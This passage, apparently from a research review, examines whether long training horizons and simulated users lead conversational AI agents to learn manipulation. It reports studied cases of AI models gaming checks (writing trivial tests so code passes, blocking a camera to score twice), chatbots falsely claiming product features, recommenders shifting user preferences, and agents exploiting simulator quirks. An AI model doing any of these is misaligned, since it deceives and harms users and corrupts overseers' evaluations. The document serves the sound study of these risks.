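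Researchers can create a positive control, a case in which the effect should occur, by writing an influence policy by hand, such as a script that praises the investor's instincts and hides the closure rate. They run this script and an honest one on the simulated user, without training, and compare the ratings over each horizon. If the influence script gets higher ratings over ten turns, this simulator rewards influence at that horizon. If it gets lower ratings, a different influence script might still do better, so several are worth trying.

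Even when influence earns more than honest help, the gain may be hard to detect. In the earlier example where an influence attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, the two earn the same on average over nine turns. Over ten turns, influence earns an average of 10.125 and honest help earns 10. If the totals have a standard deviation of 2 across conversations, researchers would need about 4,000 conversations with each script to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a training algorithm could easily miss it.

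Researchers can test whether the training algorithm can learn from delayed rewards by using a harmless task with the same reward structure as manipulation. For example, a simulated investor might dislike a question about their savings but give higher ratings later because the advice suits their situation. If the long-horizon agent learns to ask the question but doesn't learn to manipulate when manipulation would earn equally high rewards, its earlier safety training may be the reason.

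| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The long-horizon agent manipulates more, but only with users it can influence | The longer horizon led to manipulation because influence raised later ratings |
| The long-horizon agent manipulates more, even with the fixed user | Something else differs, such as how well each agent exploits the scoring |
| Both agents manipulate equally often | Manipulation earns a good rating immediately, or the short horizon is longer than it appears |
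| The short-horizon agent manipulates more | Manipulation lowers later ratings |
| Neither agent manipulates, but the hand-written policy pays | Training failed to find or reinforce a profitable strategy |
| Neither agent manipulates, and the hand-written policy does not pay | The simulator may contain no incentive to manipulate |

### When an outer loop lengthens the horizon

Even an agent trained only on immediate rewards can learn to invest in later ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this in systems that can improve their performance by changing their own future inputs. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if it is present but the learner behaves as though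 it were not. If a learner counts only immediate rewards, the incentive to change its users for a later benefit should stay hidden.

One test of the effect of horizon length used a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by 0.5 points in the current round and raises it by 1 point in the next. A long-horizon learner should therefore cooperate, while one that counts only the current round should defect.

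Ordinary learners with a horizon of one round almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this loop, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward. One likely reason is that learners that had just cooperated scored higher in the next round, so the outer loop copied them. Learners using another algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

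The proposed remedy was context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits a different learner. In most versions of the game, it reduced cooperation almost to the original level.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. In it, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With the outer loop, recommenders became accurate sooner but changed users' interests faster and by more. Context swapping did not work well here, so a remedy that works in a simple test may fail with more complicated users.

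The outer loop also made the recommenders learn faster, so this test does not isolate the effect of horizon. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop changed users more, but at low accuracy they changed users less. The simulator also guarantees some change in users, so the experiment shows only that the choice of training method can increase it.

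Chatbot developers could create a similar outer loop by accident. If they train several versions on immediate ratings and keep the one with the highest total over whole conversations, they select for influence that raises later ratings. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward because a developer would probably choose it. To compare horizons, researchers should either fix the number of updates in advance or select each version using the same horizon they used to train it.

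### Recommenders that change what users like

Carroll and colleagues compared short and long horizons more directly in their 2022 study of recommender systems. They represented each simulated user's preference as an angle. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Users near two angles chose more predictably, so recommenders could get more engagement from them. All users started near a third angle.

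Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over a long horizon. Because they had written the rules for how preferences change, they could calculate how much the chosen items were worth to users by different standards. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Value of the chosen items | Short horizon | Long horizon |
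|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement, but the items users chose had almost no value according to their initial preferences. The long-horizon recommender also does worse in the last row, which uses random recommendations as the no-influence baseline. It pushed users strongly towards one region of preferences, while the short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way but much less.

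Carroll and colleagues then added the other two standards to the reward. The long-horizon recommender now scored higher than the short-horizon one on both, with 6.21 against 3.61 by initial preferences and 4.57 against 3.10 by the random baseline. In this simulator, a longer horizon made the recommender better at changing users when the reward counted only engagement, and better at avoiding unwanted changes when the reward penalized them.

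This is good evidence that a longer horizon can increase a recommender's influence on preferences, but Carroll and colleagues chose the setup so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive. They say that not all real settings will work this way. The result also doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to do the same through conversation, where it has far more possible actions than the six types of recommendation list available here.

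### The ten-turn runs with language models

Williams and colleagues briefly describe exploratory runs in which they trained language models over horizons of up to ten turns. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two turns. They concluded that their training method did not optimize well enough over long horizons, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

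This explanation is plausible. The method learns from strategies the agent happens to try, and the agent is much less likely to try one that takes several turns. Suppose the agent takes each step with a probability of 10% and is rewarded only if it takes all of them. In a batch of 160 conversations, a one-step strategy appears about 16 times and a two-step strategy once or twice. A five-step strategy appears about once in 625 batches. If the early steps also get poor ratings, training may make them even rarer before the agent completes the strategy.

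The method labels whole conversations, so when one manipulative reply raises the total score of a ten-turn conversation, the other nine replies are credited too. Over many conversations, the credit given to replies that didn't help should average out, but each round labels only ten conversations thumbs-up.

However, the longer horizon may also have added little incentive to manipulate users. If the exploratory runs used simulated users like those in the main experiments, most of whom reward harmful replies immediately, even a perfect optimizer might have shown no increase in manipulation.

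The lack of a significant increase is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. Testing a hand-written policy could have shown whether slowly influencing these users earned more reward than flattering them immediately. Training on a harmless task with delayed reward could have shown whether the method could learn over ten turns.

Training methods have improved since then. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents to use tools over as many as 75 turns, starting with fewer turns and adding more as the agent improves. When the limit was long from the start, the agent often went wrong early and then took many useless actions. *MIMESIS* trains agents on complete conversations with a fixed user simulator. Researchers could use such methods to repeat the ten-turn comparison, as long as both agents get the same schedule of conversation lengths.

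### Horizon experiments without a user

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the horizon more cleanly, though its agents did not interact with users. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The first step earned a reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple to catch bad code. When trained on the total reward, the model learned to write trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Training each step only on its own reward prevented this and led to code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

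Both agents had two steps and received the same rewards. Farquhar and colleagues ran each version with ten random seeds and confirmed that both agents had tried the exploit during training. The short-horizon agent therefore had a chance to learn it, but its training gave it no incentive to make the tests easier.

Farquhar and colleagues tested more horizon lengths in a small grid world, where an agent must push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a block go in, but the agent can put a block in front of the camera and score twice. They mostly used an algorithm that calculates the best actions directly, which avoids the optimizer problem in the ten-turn runs. They also gave the agent extra rewards for steps that looked useful for the intended task. When these rewards were accurate, agents with short horizons pushed in one block as intended, and those with longer horizons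 blocked the camera. When the rewards were inaccurate, agents with very short horizons failed the task, but some intermediate horizons still produced the intended behaviour.

This supports the general prediction that longer horizons make multi-step exploits more likely, but it can't show whether those exploits would include influencing a person.

### Feedback after the consequences

A longer horizon sometimes reduces misleading behaviour. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer who needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer can't see which products have the feature and has to ask the chatbot, then buys one of three products or nothing.

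In one condition, the customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In the other, called hindsight simulation, a language model first simulated the outcome of the purchase, so the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

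With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the true score both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in these two ways on 200 people, who chose what to ask and received replies prepared in advance.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
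|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings alone would not have shown the difference. This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can matter for real users, at least in a shop where they soon find out whether they were misled.

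However, the experiment changed what the customer knew when giving a rating, but not how many future turns counted in the chatbot's training, so it didn't compare optimization horizons. A long-horizon agent whose users never discover its lies would have no such reason to become more honest.

Hindsight also works here because the customer's requirement stays fixed. If the chatbot could persuade the customer that resolution doesn't matter, the customer might still be satisfied after seeing the product. Asking Bob for his rating after he has become a conspiracy theorist has the same problem. Learning that the restaurant closed would expose a false claim about its chances, but might not expose a gradual change in how much risk the investor is willing to take.

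Farquhar and colleagues have a different objection, which is that rewards based on later outcomes can bring back multi-step exploits even if training counts only one step at a time. They would rather have an overseer judge whether each action looks useful before its consequences are known. Their approach does not address immediate flattery, and hindsight ratings address it only if later events reveal the harm.

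### Experiments still missing in 2026

As of early December 2026, no experiment published this year appears to vary only the optimization horizon of a conversational agent and measure how much it manipulates users. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), among the closest work, considers short-horizon and long-horizon recommendations for simulated users whose trust can change, but it doesn't study manipulation. It also derives the short-horizon policy mathematically and trains the long-horizon one by reinforcement learning, so a comparison would mix the effect of horizon with the effect of method.

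The simulated court of Wei and colleagues could support a more direct test, because it reports its belief in the defendant's guilt after each of the prosecutor's three arguments. Researchers could give two prosecutors three turns each, training one on the immediate change in belief from each argument and the other on the total change from that argument to the end of the trial. But the prosecutor's goal is to change the court's belief at either horizon, so this would only test whether a longer horizon changes how it persuades. To test whether an agent learns influence as a way to get better ratings, researchers need a user who rates each reply and whose later ratings depend on what the agent did earlier.

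## Whether simulated users respond to influence as people do

A better experiment on optimization horizons would still depend on whether the simulated user's beliefs and ratings respond to the agent as a person's would. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving people and simulated users the same conversations, arguments or tasks. They didn't vary the horizon, but their results show which kinds of influence a simulator is likely to get wrong.

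### People and their simulated twins

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. One was an ordinary Llama model, one was further trained on everyone's earlier ratings, one was also trained to suit the individual, and one was given information about the person in its prompt. Participants did this four times, on topics including a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

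GPT-4o then played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, values and description of how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the person's real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations with the chatbots first, as a simulated user does in training.

| Measure | Simulated user reads the person's conversations | Simulated user holds its own | The person's own ratings |
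|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the chatbots | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Average agreement with the individual's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Picked the individual's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The second row uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. The last column sets a realistic upper limit by comparing each person's ranking with the scores they gave in the same session. Random guessing would pick the favourite 25% of the time. The simulated users matched the group's preferences closely but predicted individuals' preferences poorly. Better simulators may do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Kirk and colleagues call their prompting relatively naive.

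People and simulated users were both more likely to prefer a sycophantic chatbot, one that flattered them or agreed too readily, and the effect was about equally strong. This is reassuring for experiments on immediate flattery. But simulated users placed less value than people did on relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot presents itself as a friend rather than a tool. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking increased the odds of a person ranking the chatbot best by 12%, but reduced the odds of a simulated user doing so by about 4%.

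The simulated users were also more sycophantic towards the chatbot than people were (averaging 3.4 against 1.2 on a ten-point scale) and volunteered more personal information (3.9 against 2.5, also out of ten). An agent can more easily work out how to influence someone who reveals more. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the real ones did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real users varied most.

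### A feedback loop that partly reverses

Kirk and colleagues also studied how users and chatbots affected each other, in conversations with at least three user turns. They estimated how well each side's score on one turn predicted the other side's score on the next, after accounting for the other side's own previous score.

| Association with the next turn | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
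| Chatbot's sycophancy → user's | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's sycophancy → chatbot's | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Chatbot's relationship-seeking → user's | +0.074 | −0.016 |
| User's relationship-seeking → chatbot's | +0.139 | −0.084 |

When chatbots talked with people, sycophancy from either one predicted more sycophancy from the other, but with simulated users, the chatbots became less sycophantic after the user became more so. The same chatbots took part in both experiments, so the reversal probably comes from what the simulated users wrote. The simulated users were much more sycophantic than people from their second message on. This may have made the chatbots react differently, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

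Simulated users' relationship-seeking depended mostly on their own previous level and hardly at all on the chatbot's (the −0.016 is not statistically significant). An agent trained on such users would therefore get little evidence that acting like a friend makes a user friendlier. These figures are all associations, so a third factor, such as the topic, could explain part of them.

An error in this loop matters more in longer conversations because its effects accumulate. Suppose a user becomes one point more sycophantic and stays that way, and that 60% of any change in the chatbot's sycophancy carries over to its next turn. After $n$ turns, the chatbot's sycophancy has changed by

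$$\Delta_n = b\,(1 + 0.6 + \dots + 0.6^{\,n-1}) = b\,\frac{1-0.6^{\,n}}{0.4}$$

Here $b$ is 0.151 with real users and −0.084 with simulated ones. The difference between the two is 0.24 points after one turn, 0.46 after three and 0.58 after ten. The difference per turn levels off, but the total keeps growing and reaches about 5 points after ten turns. The 60% is an assumption, and the measured effects are small for a ten-point scale. Training could make these effects matter more, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward.

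The error mainly affects long-horizon agents, because only their training counts the later ratings that depend on the loop. It can therefore distort the comparison between horizons even if the simulated user rates individual replies accurately.

### Which arguments change minds

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark the replies that changed their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight language models then role-played the poster and judged each reply separately.

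The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5). The models saw only the post and the reply, and Chen and colleagues did not test how well another person would have predicted the poster's reaction, so some of the disagreement may be unavoidable.

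Some models accepted too many replies and others too few. The posters had accepted half of the replies, because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80%, and GLM-4.7 about a third. When the prompt asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, instead of playing the poster, its acceptance rate fell to about 20%. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. A designer can therefore unintentionally make a simulated user several times more or less susceptible by choosing between these two common ways of writing the prompt.

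The models also responded to different features of the arguments than people did. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of people and 24% of the models on average, although such appeals made up just 1% of the replies. The models gave more weight than people did to appeals based on expertise or personal experience.

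In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with three claims, about universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each claim, participants then read three Reddit comments and rated their agreement again. Six language models simulated each participant's second rating, using the person's first rating, demographics and personality scores.

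Five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias in the average second rating. But their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on the five-point scale. The simulated users changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with people's rankings (−0.04 to 0.02). An agent could therefore learn an argument's average effect accurately but learn the wrong reasons for it.

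Simulated users who change their beliefs slightly but often can also make influence over many turns look too reliable. Suppose each message raises a simulated investor's belief in the restaurant by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that one in ten real investors moves by 50 points after the first message and then stops, while the rest never move. After one message, both groups have moved by 5 points on average. After ten, the simulated investors have moved by 50 points and the real ones still by only 5 on average. This example is extreme, but about half of the participants whose beliefs Moore and colleagues traced through a conversation barely moved.

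Pohl and colleagues also had the models make up the participants' first ratings as well as their second. All six models produced too few extreme opinions, and their second ratings differed significantly from people's. The researchers warn of "simulation drift", in which each round starts from the previous round's errors and so moves further from realistic beliefs. They did not test this prediction by running several rounds. If it is correct, a simulated user that starts a ten-turn conversation with a real person's belief may no longer be realistic by the fifth turn.

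Simulated users also conform to other people's opinions more readily than real people do. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used twelve models to simulate 341 participants from an earlier experiment. The participants had rated political statements and seen other people's ratings, after which they could revise their own. Eleven of the models moved towards the group more consistently than the real participants did, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The models conformed after seeing only ratings, without any arguments.

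### Belief shift in manipulative conversations

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that are closer to the restaurant example than Reddit comments are, because some involve an agent with a hidden aim. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK who wanted advice on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o was instructed to steer the person towards a hidden goal, which could be harmful or beneficial. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, such as the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

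Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual belief shift ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference for most models.

These results look weaker when compared with the much simpler rule of always predicting no change. People's beliefs moved up or down by about 16 points on average, so that rule would be wrong by about 16 points on average. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points on average and Llama-3.1-70B by 16.6. The models predicted to some extent who would move more, but they were little better than the rule at predicting the size of the shift. Their task was also easier than a simulated user's, because they were given what the real person had written during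 the conversation.

The direction of the average error again depended on the model. GPT-4o predicted slightly too little belief shift, while Gemini-2.0-Flash and Llama predicted slightly too much. Llama's predictions were worse for conversations with a harmful hidden goal, where it overestimated the shift. An experiment that used Llama to predict belief shift could therefore exaggerate the effect of harmful influence more than that of beneficial influence.

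Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation would identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. They had GPT-4o check the conversations for things such as deception, unfairness and manipulative tactics, using prompts from four earlier projects. Eight of the nine resulting measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift. The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

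This result means that researchers can't use a count of tactics to estimate how far an agent changed people's beliefs. Such a count is better evidence of process harm. The result doesn't show that manipulative tactics are ineffective, because the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, and one rating before and one after a conversation is a noisy measure.

In a study of spoken conversations with people, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that sycophancy was nearly universal and affected participants' experience of the interaction, but not how much their opinions changed. A simulator could therefore accurately predict how people rate flattery and still be wrong about its effect on their beliefs.

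### Cooperative users and generous ratings

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service problems such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same agent handled the tasks for 451 people and then for 31 simulated users.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were more polite, complained less and gave more information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, simulated customers often suggested another approach, whereas a real customer might have called the agent ridiculous. The agent succeeded less often with four simulators trained specifically to behave like users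 than it did with people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following the task instructions.

The simulators also rated the agent too highly. Zhou and colleagues had one of them, GPT-5.1, rate the conversations that real customers had already rated. On scales with three to five options, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than the customers did for being human-like and 0.83 points higher for whether the customer would use it again, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task.

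In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on these findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more realistic. But its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates matched theirs less closely. Correcting one visible flaw in a simulated user can therefore make others worse.

Simulated customers can understate an agent's success with people as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded with 31% of US participants on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The researchers had chosen three tasks for each level of simulated success using five runs per task, so luck in those runs would produce part of this pattern even with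 a perfect simulator.

The error also varied between groups. Among US participants, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If simulators misjudge susceptibility just as unevenly, an agent could be much more manipulative with some groups than the simulation suggests.

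### Errors in both directions

Each error in how simulated users respond affects some kinds of influence more than others, so these studies don't support a single correction for simulated results, such as assuming that manipulation will always be weaker with people.

| How simulated users differ from people | Evidence | Likely effect on manipulation in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| They conform more to other people's opinions | Proma and colleagues | Overstates social pressure |
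| They complain less when something goes wrong | Zhou and colleagues | Overstates what an agent can get away with |
| They change their beliefs often but slightly | Pohl and colleagues | Overstates gradual influence and understates sudden changes of mind |
| They respond less to purely emotional appeals | Chen and colleagues | Understates emotional manipulation |
| They place less value on relationship-seeking | Kirk and colleagues | Understates influence through friendship |
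| They are more alike | Kirk and colleagues | Understates targeting of unusual users |

The fifth row matters most for long horizons, because a friendship takes many turns to build. Kirk and colleagues also cite evidence that repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI can create emotional attachment. Neither their single session with people nor the simulation could capture this effect.

Overly positive ratings can bias the result in either direction. In the restaurant example, influence yields a net gain when the horizon is longer than $1 + c/g$ turns, where $c$ is the loss in the first turn and $g$ is the gain in each later turn. The table shows how this threshold changes when a simulated investor is more generous than a real one.

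| Investor | Rating for honest help | Rating for pressure | Rating once excited | Influence pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 turns |
| Simulated, more generous about everything | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 turns |
| Simulated, more generous about honest help | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 turns |
| Simulated, more generous about pressure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 turns |

If the simulated investor adds the same amount to every rating, the agent's incentive to manipulate doesn't change. The incentive weakens if honest help gets more of the extra generosity, and strengthens if pressure does. The average rating can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to compare simulated users' ratings with people's separately for honest and manipulative replies. The customer-service conversations don't allow this comparison because the agent in them wasn't trying to manipulate anyone.

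### Whether rankings survive individual errors

Errors about individuals may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which of two agents manipulates more, as long as the simulated users rank the agents correctly. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggest that simulated users can do this, but they cover only four chatbots, and a random ranking of four would be completely right one time in 24. The simulated users who read people's own conversations also swapped the two best chatbots, which people had rated close together.

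In the same experiment, simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot in their prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2%. People ranked the chatbot in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users' errors largely cancelled out in the overall ranking because the researchers had randomised the order, so the bias helped and hurt each chatbot about equally. If one chatbot had always come first, the ranking could have been badly wrong.

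Errors in the feedback loop are harder to randomise away when comparing horizons, because they don't affect both agents equally.

A high rank correlation can also come from one obvious difference. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used language models to simulate people deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up themselves, and compared them with human data across 15 combinations of subject and how certain the AI sounded. In the original human data, people relied on the AI 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 6% to 15% when it sounded unsure.

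One model, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked these combinations much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. Yet its estimates of how often people would rely on the AI were wrong by 31 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were wrong by 20 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Ranking the combinations only by how certain the AI sounded would have given a rank correlation of 0.94, so the model's high correlation is weak evidence that it could detect subtler effects.

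In other fields too, simulated users are less reliable when the systems being compared are similar. *AutoSim* (2026), which uses simulated users to rank search systems, matched the reference ranking where systems clearly differed in quality. Among the six closest systems, the rank correlation was 0.33 in one year's data and 0.87 in the next year's. Agents trained with different horizons may be just as hard to tell apart, especially near the break-even point. In persuasion, changing the simulator can reverse the ranking, as it did for Moore and colleagues' repeating persuader.

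Using several simulators can reveal that a result depends on one of them, but agreement between them doesn't show that they are right about people. Chen and colleagues found that language models agreed with one another much more than with the people they were simulating. *Wrong Together* (2026) likewise treats whether simulators agree and whether they are valid as separate questions, and says that researchers must check any correction to simulated estimates against human evidence.

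The chatbots that Kirk and colleagues ranked had also never been trained on the simulated users that judged them. An agent that is trained on a simulated user learns to do whatever that user rewards more than a real person would. A simulator can therefore rank existing agents correctly and still poorly predict how an agent trained on it will behave.

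## Whether agents trained on simulated users behave the same way with people

Simulated users that sound human can still train an agent to behave wrongly if they reward replies that people wouldn't. The agent could learn better behaviour from simulated users whose ratings are realistic, even if their messages are stilted.

Making a simulator more realistic in one respect may not improve training. Real customers often leave out details, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, randomly removed about 40% of the sentences from simulated customers' replies. With a standard training algorithm, agents trained on these incomplete replies handled such replies no better than agents trained on complete ones. The larger of two models succeeded on 39.2% of shopping tasks after training on incomplete replies and 41.2% after training on complete ones. On booking tasks, the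 rates were 74.8% and 74.6%. With a new algorithm that gives credit to individual turns, training on incomplete replies did help on the booking tasks.

To find out what a simulator teaches, researchers therefore have to train an agent on it and then test that agent with people.

### One assistant trained on different simulators

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only the simulated user. All four simulators used the same underlying language model. Three role-played a user, and one was fine-tuned on WildChat. Conversations lasted up to five exchanges, and judge models rewarded the assistant for being helpful over the whole conversation.

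The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

People preferred the assistant trained on the simplest role-playing user to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). This is statistically no different from chance, though a small gain is still possible. People preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained on the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

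Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Judge models not used in training compared the replies.

| Training simulator | Preferred to untrained assistant, WildBench | Preferred to untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, with real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
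| Role-playing, with real openings and personas | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned, with real opening messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The human study used only the weakest of the role-playing simulators, so it doesn't show that all of them are useless. That simulator also made up its opening messages, while the fine-tuned one started from real ones. On WildBench, real openings alone account for about a third of the gap between the two.

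A more capable language model didn't make a significantly better role-playing user. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the best role-playing simulator with a newer one more than twice as large, the win rate on WildBench went from 61.3% to 63.3%, within the margin of error. With the fine-tuned simulator, a larger model raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like the people it plays.

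The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role play and editing. It made no significant difference in maths and coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong regardless of the user. Manipulation depends heavily on how the user reacts, so the choice of simulator should matter at least as much when testing for it.

### What this means for learned manipulation

Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred, but not whether any assistant manipulated people. Manipulation would have done little to raise the assistants' scores in training, because the judges knew what the user wanted and scored how well the assistant provided it. Any conclusion about manipulation therefore has to be inferred from the study's results.

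The result gives some reason to doubt that manipulation learned in simulation would work on people. Training with a role-playing user greatly improved the assistant's scores with that user, yet people noticed no improvement. Since ordinary helpfulness can fail to carry over to people, a tactic for getting a cautious investor excited could also fail. The same doubt applies to the results of Williams and colleagues, who also used prompted language models to simulate vulnerable users.

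An agent can harm people even if it fails to please them. After training, a chatbot keeps the habits it has learned, whether or not real users reward them. If it learned to encourage gambling because simulated gamblers liked that, it may encourage real gamblers too. Some will dislike the advice but others will follow it, so a study of which chatbot people prefer could show no overall gain even though some people had been harmed.

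El and Zou's sales pitches and Liang and colleagues' misleading shopping chatbot came from models trained on users simulated by prompted language models. Both affected real people, but each involved only a single message or a short conversation. People and simulated users liked sycophancy about equally in PRISM-X, so flattery may transfer to people just as easily.

Whether influence over many turns carries over to people is more doubtful. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained on it outperformed one trained on a role-playing user by a wider margin as conversations got longer. People's preference for it also tended to grow in later turns, although the data for each turn are limited. An agent trained for a long horizon on a role-playing user may therefore learn strategies that fail with people after the first few turns.

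If assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators learn skills that work on people, they may also learn manipulation that works on people. This would make a simulated study more informative, but it would also make the resulting agent more dangerous to release.

### How an agent exploits its simulator

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, found what looks like simulator exploitation while training customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, to 0.1 in one run, which made the customer's replies very predictable, and to 1.0 in another, which made them more varied. The reward depended on whether the agent made the right changes to a database, so pleasing the customer was not enough.

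The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 simulated the customer in tests, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer. The agent trained on more varied replies earned lower rewards, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the other agent's.

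Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to phrase its messages so that the simulated customer gives extra hints or more favourable replies. They don't identify any such phrases, so their agent may instead have become worse at dealing with customers who write differently. A researcher who watched only the training reward would have missed the decline. The test doesn't show how either agent would have done with people.

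An agent can probably exploit a simulated user more easily in a study of manipulation, where the reward is often the simulated user's own rating. The agent can then exploit quirks in how the simulated user rates as well as in what it writes.

Long horizons make the problem worse, because a fine-tuned simulator becomes less reliable as conversations move away from its training data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so errors have less time to build up. They acknowledge that an agent trained this way may not learn strategies whose benefits come later. This would remove the behaviour researchers studying long horizons want to observe.

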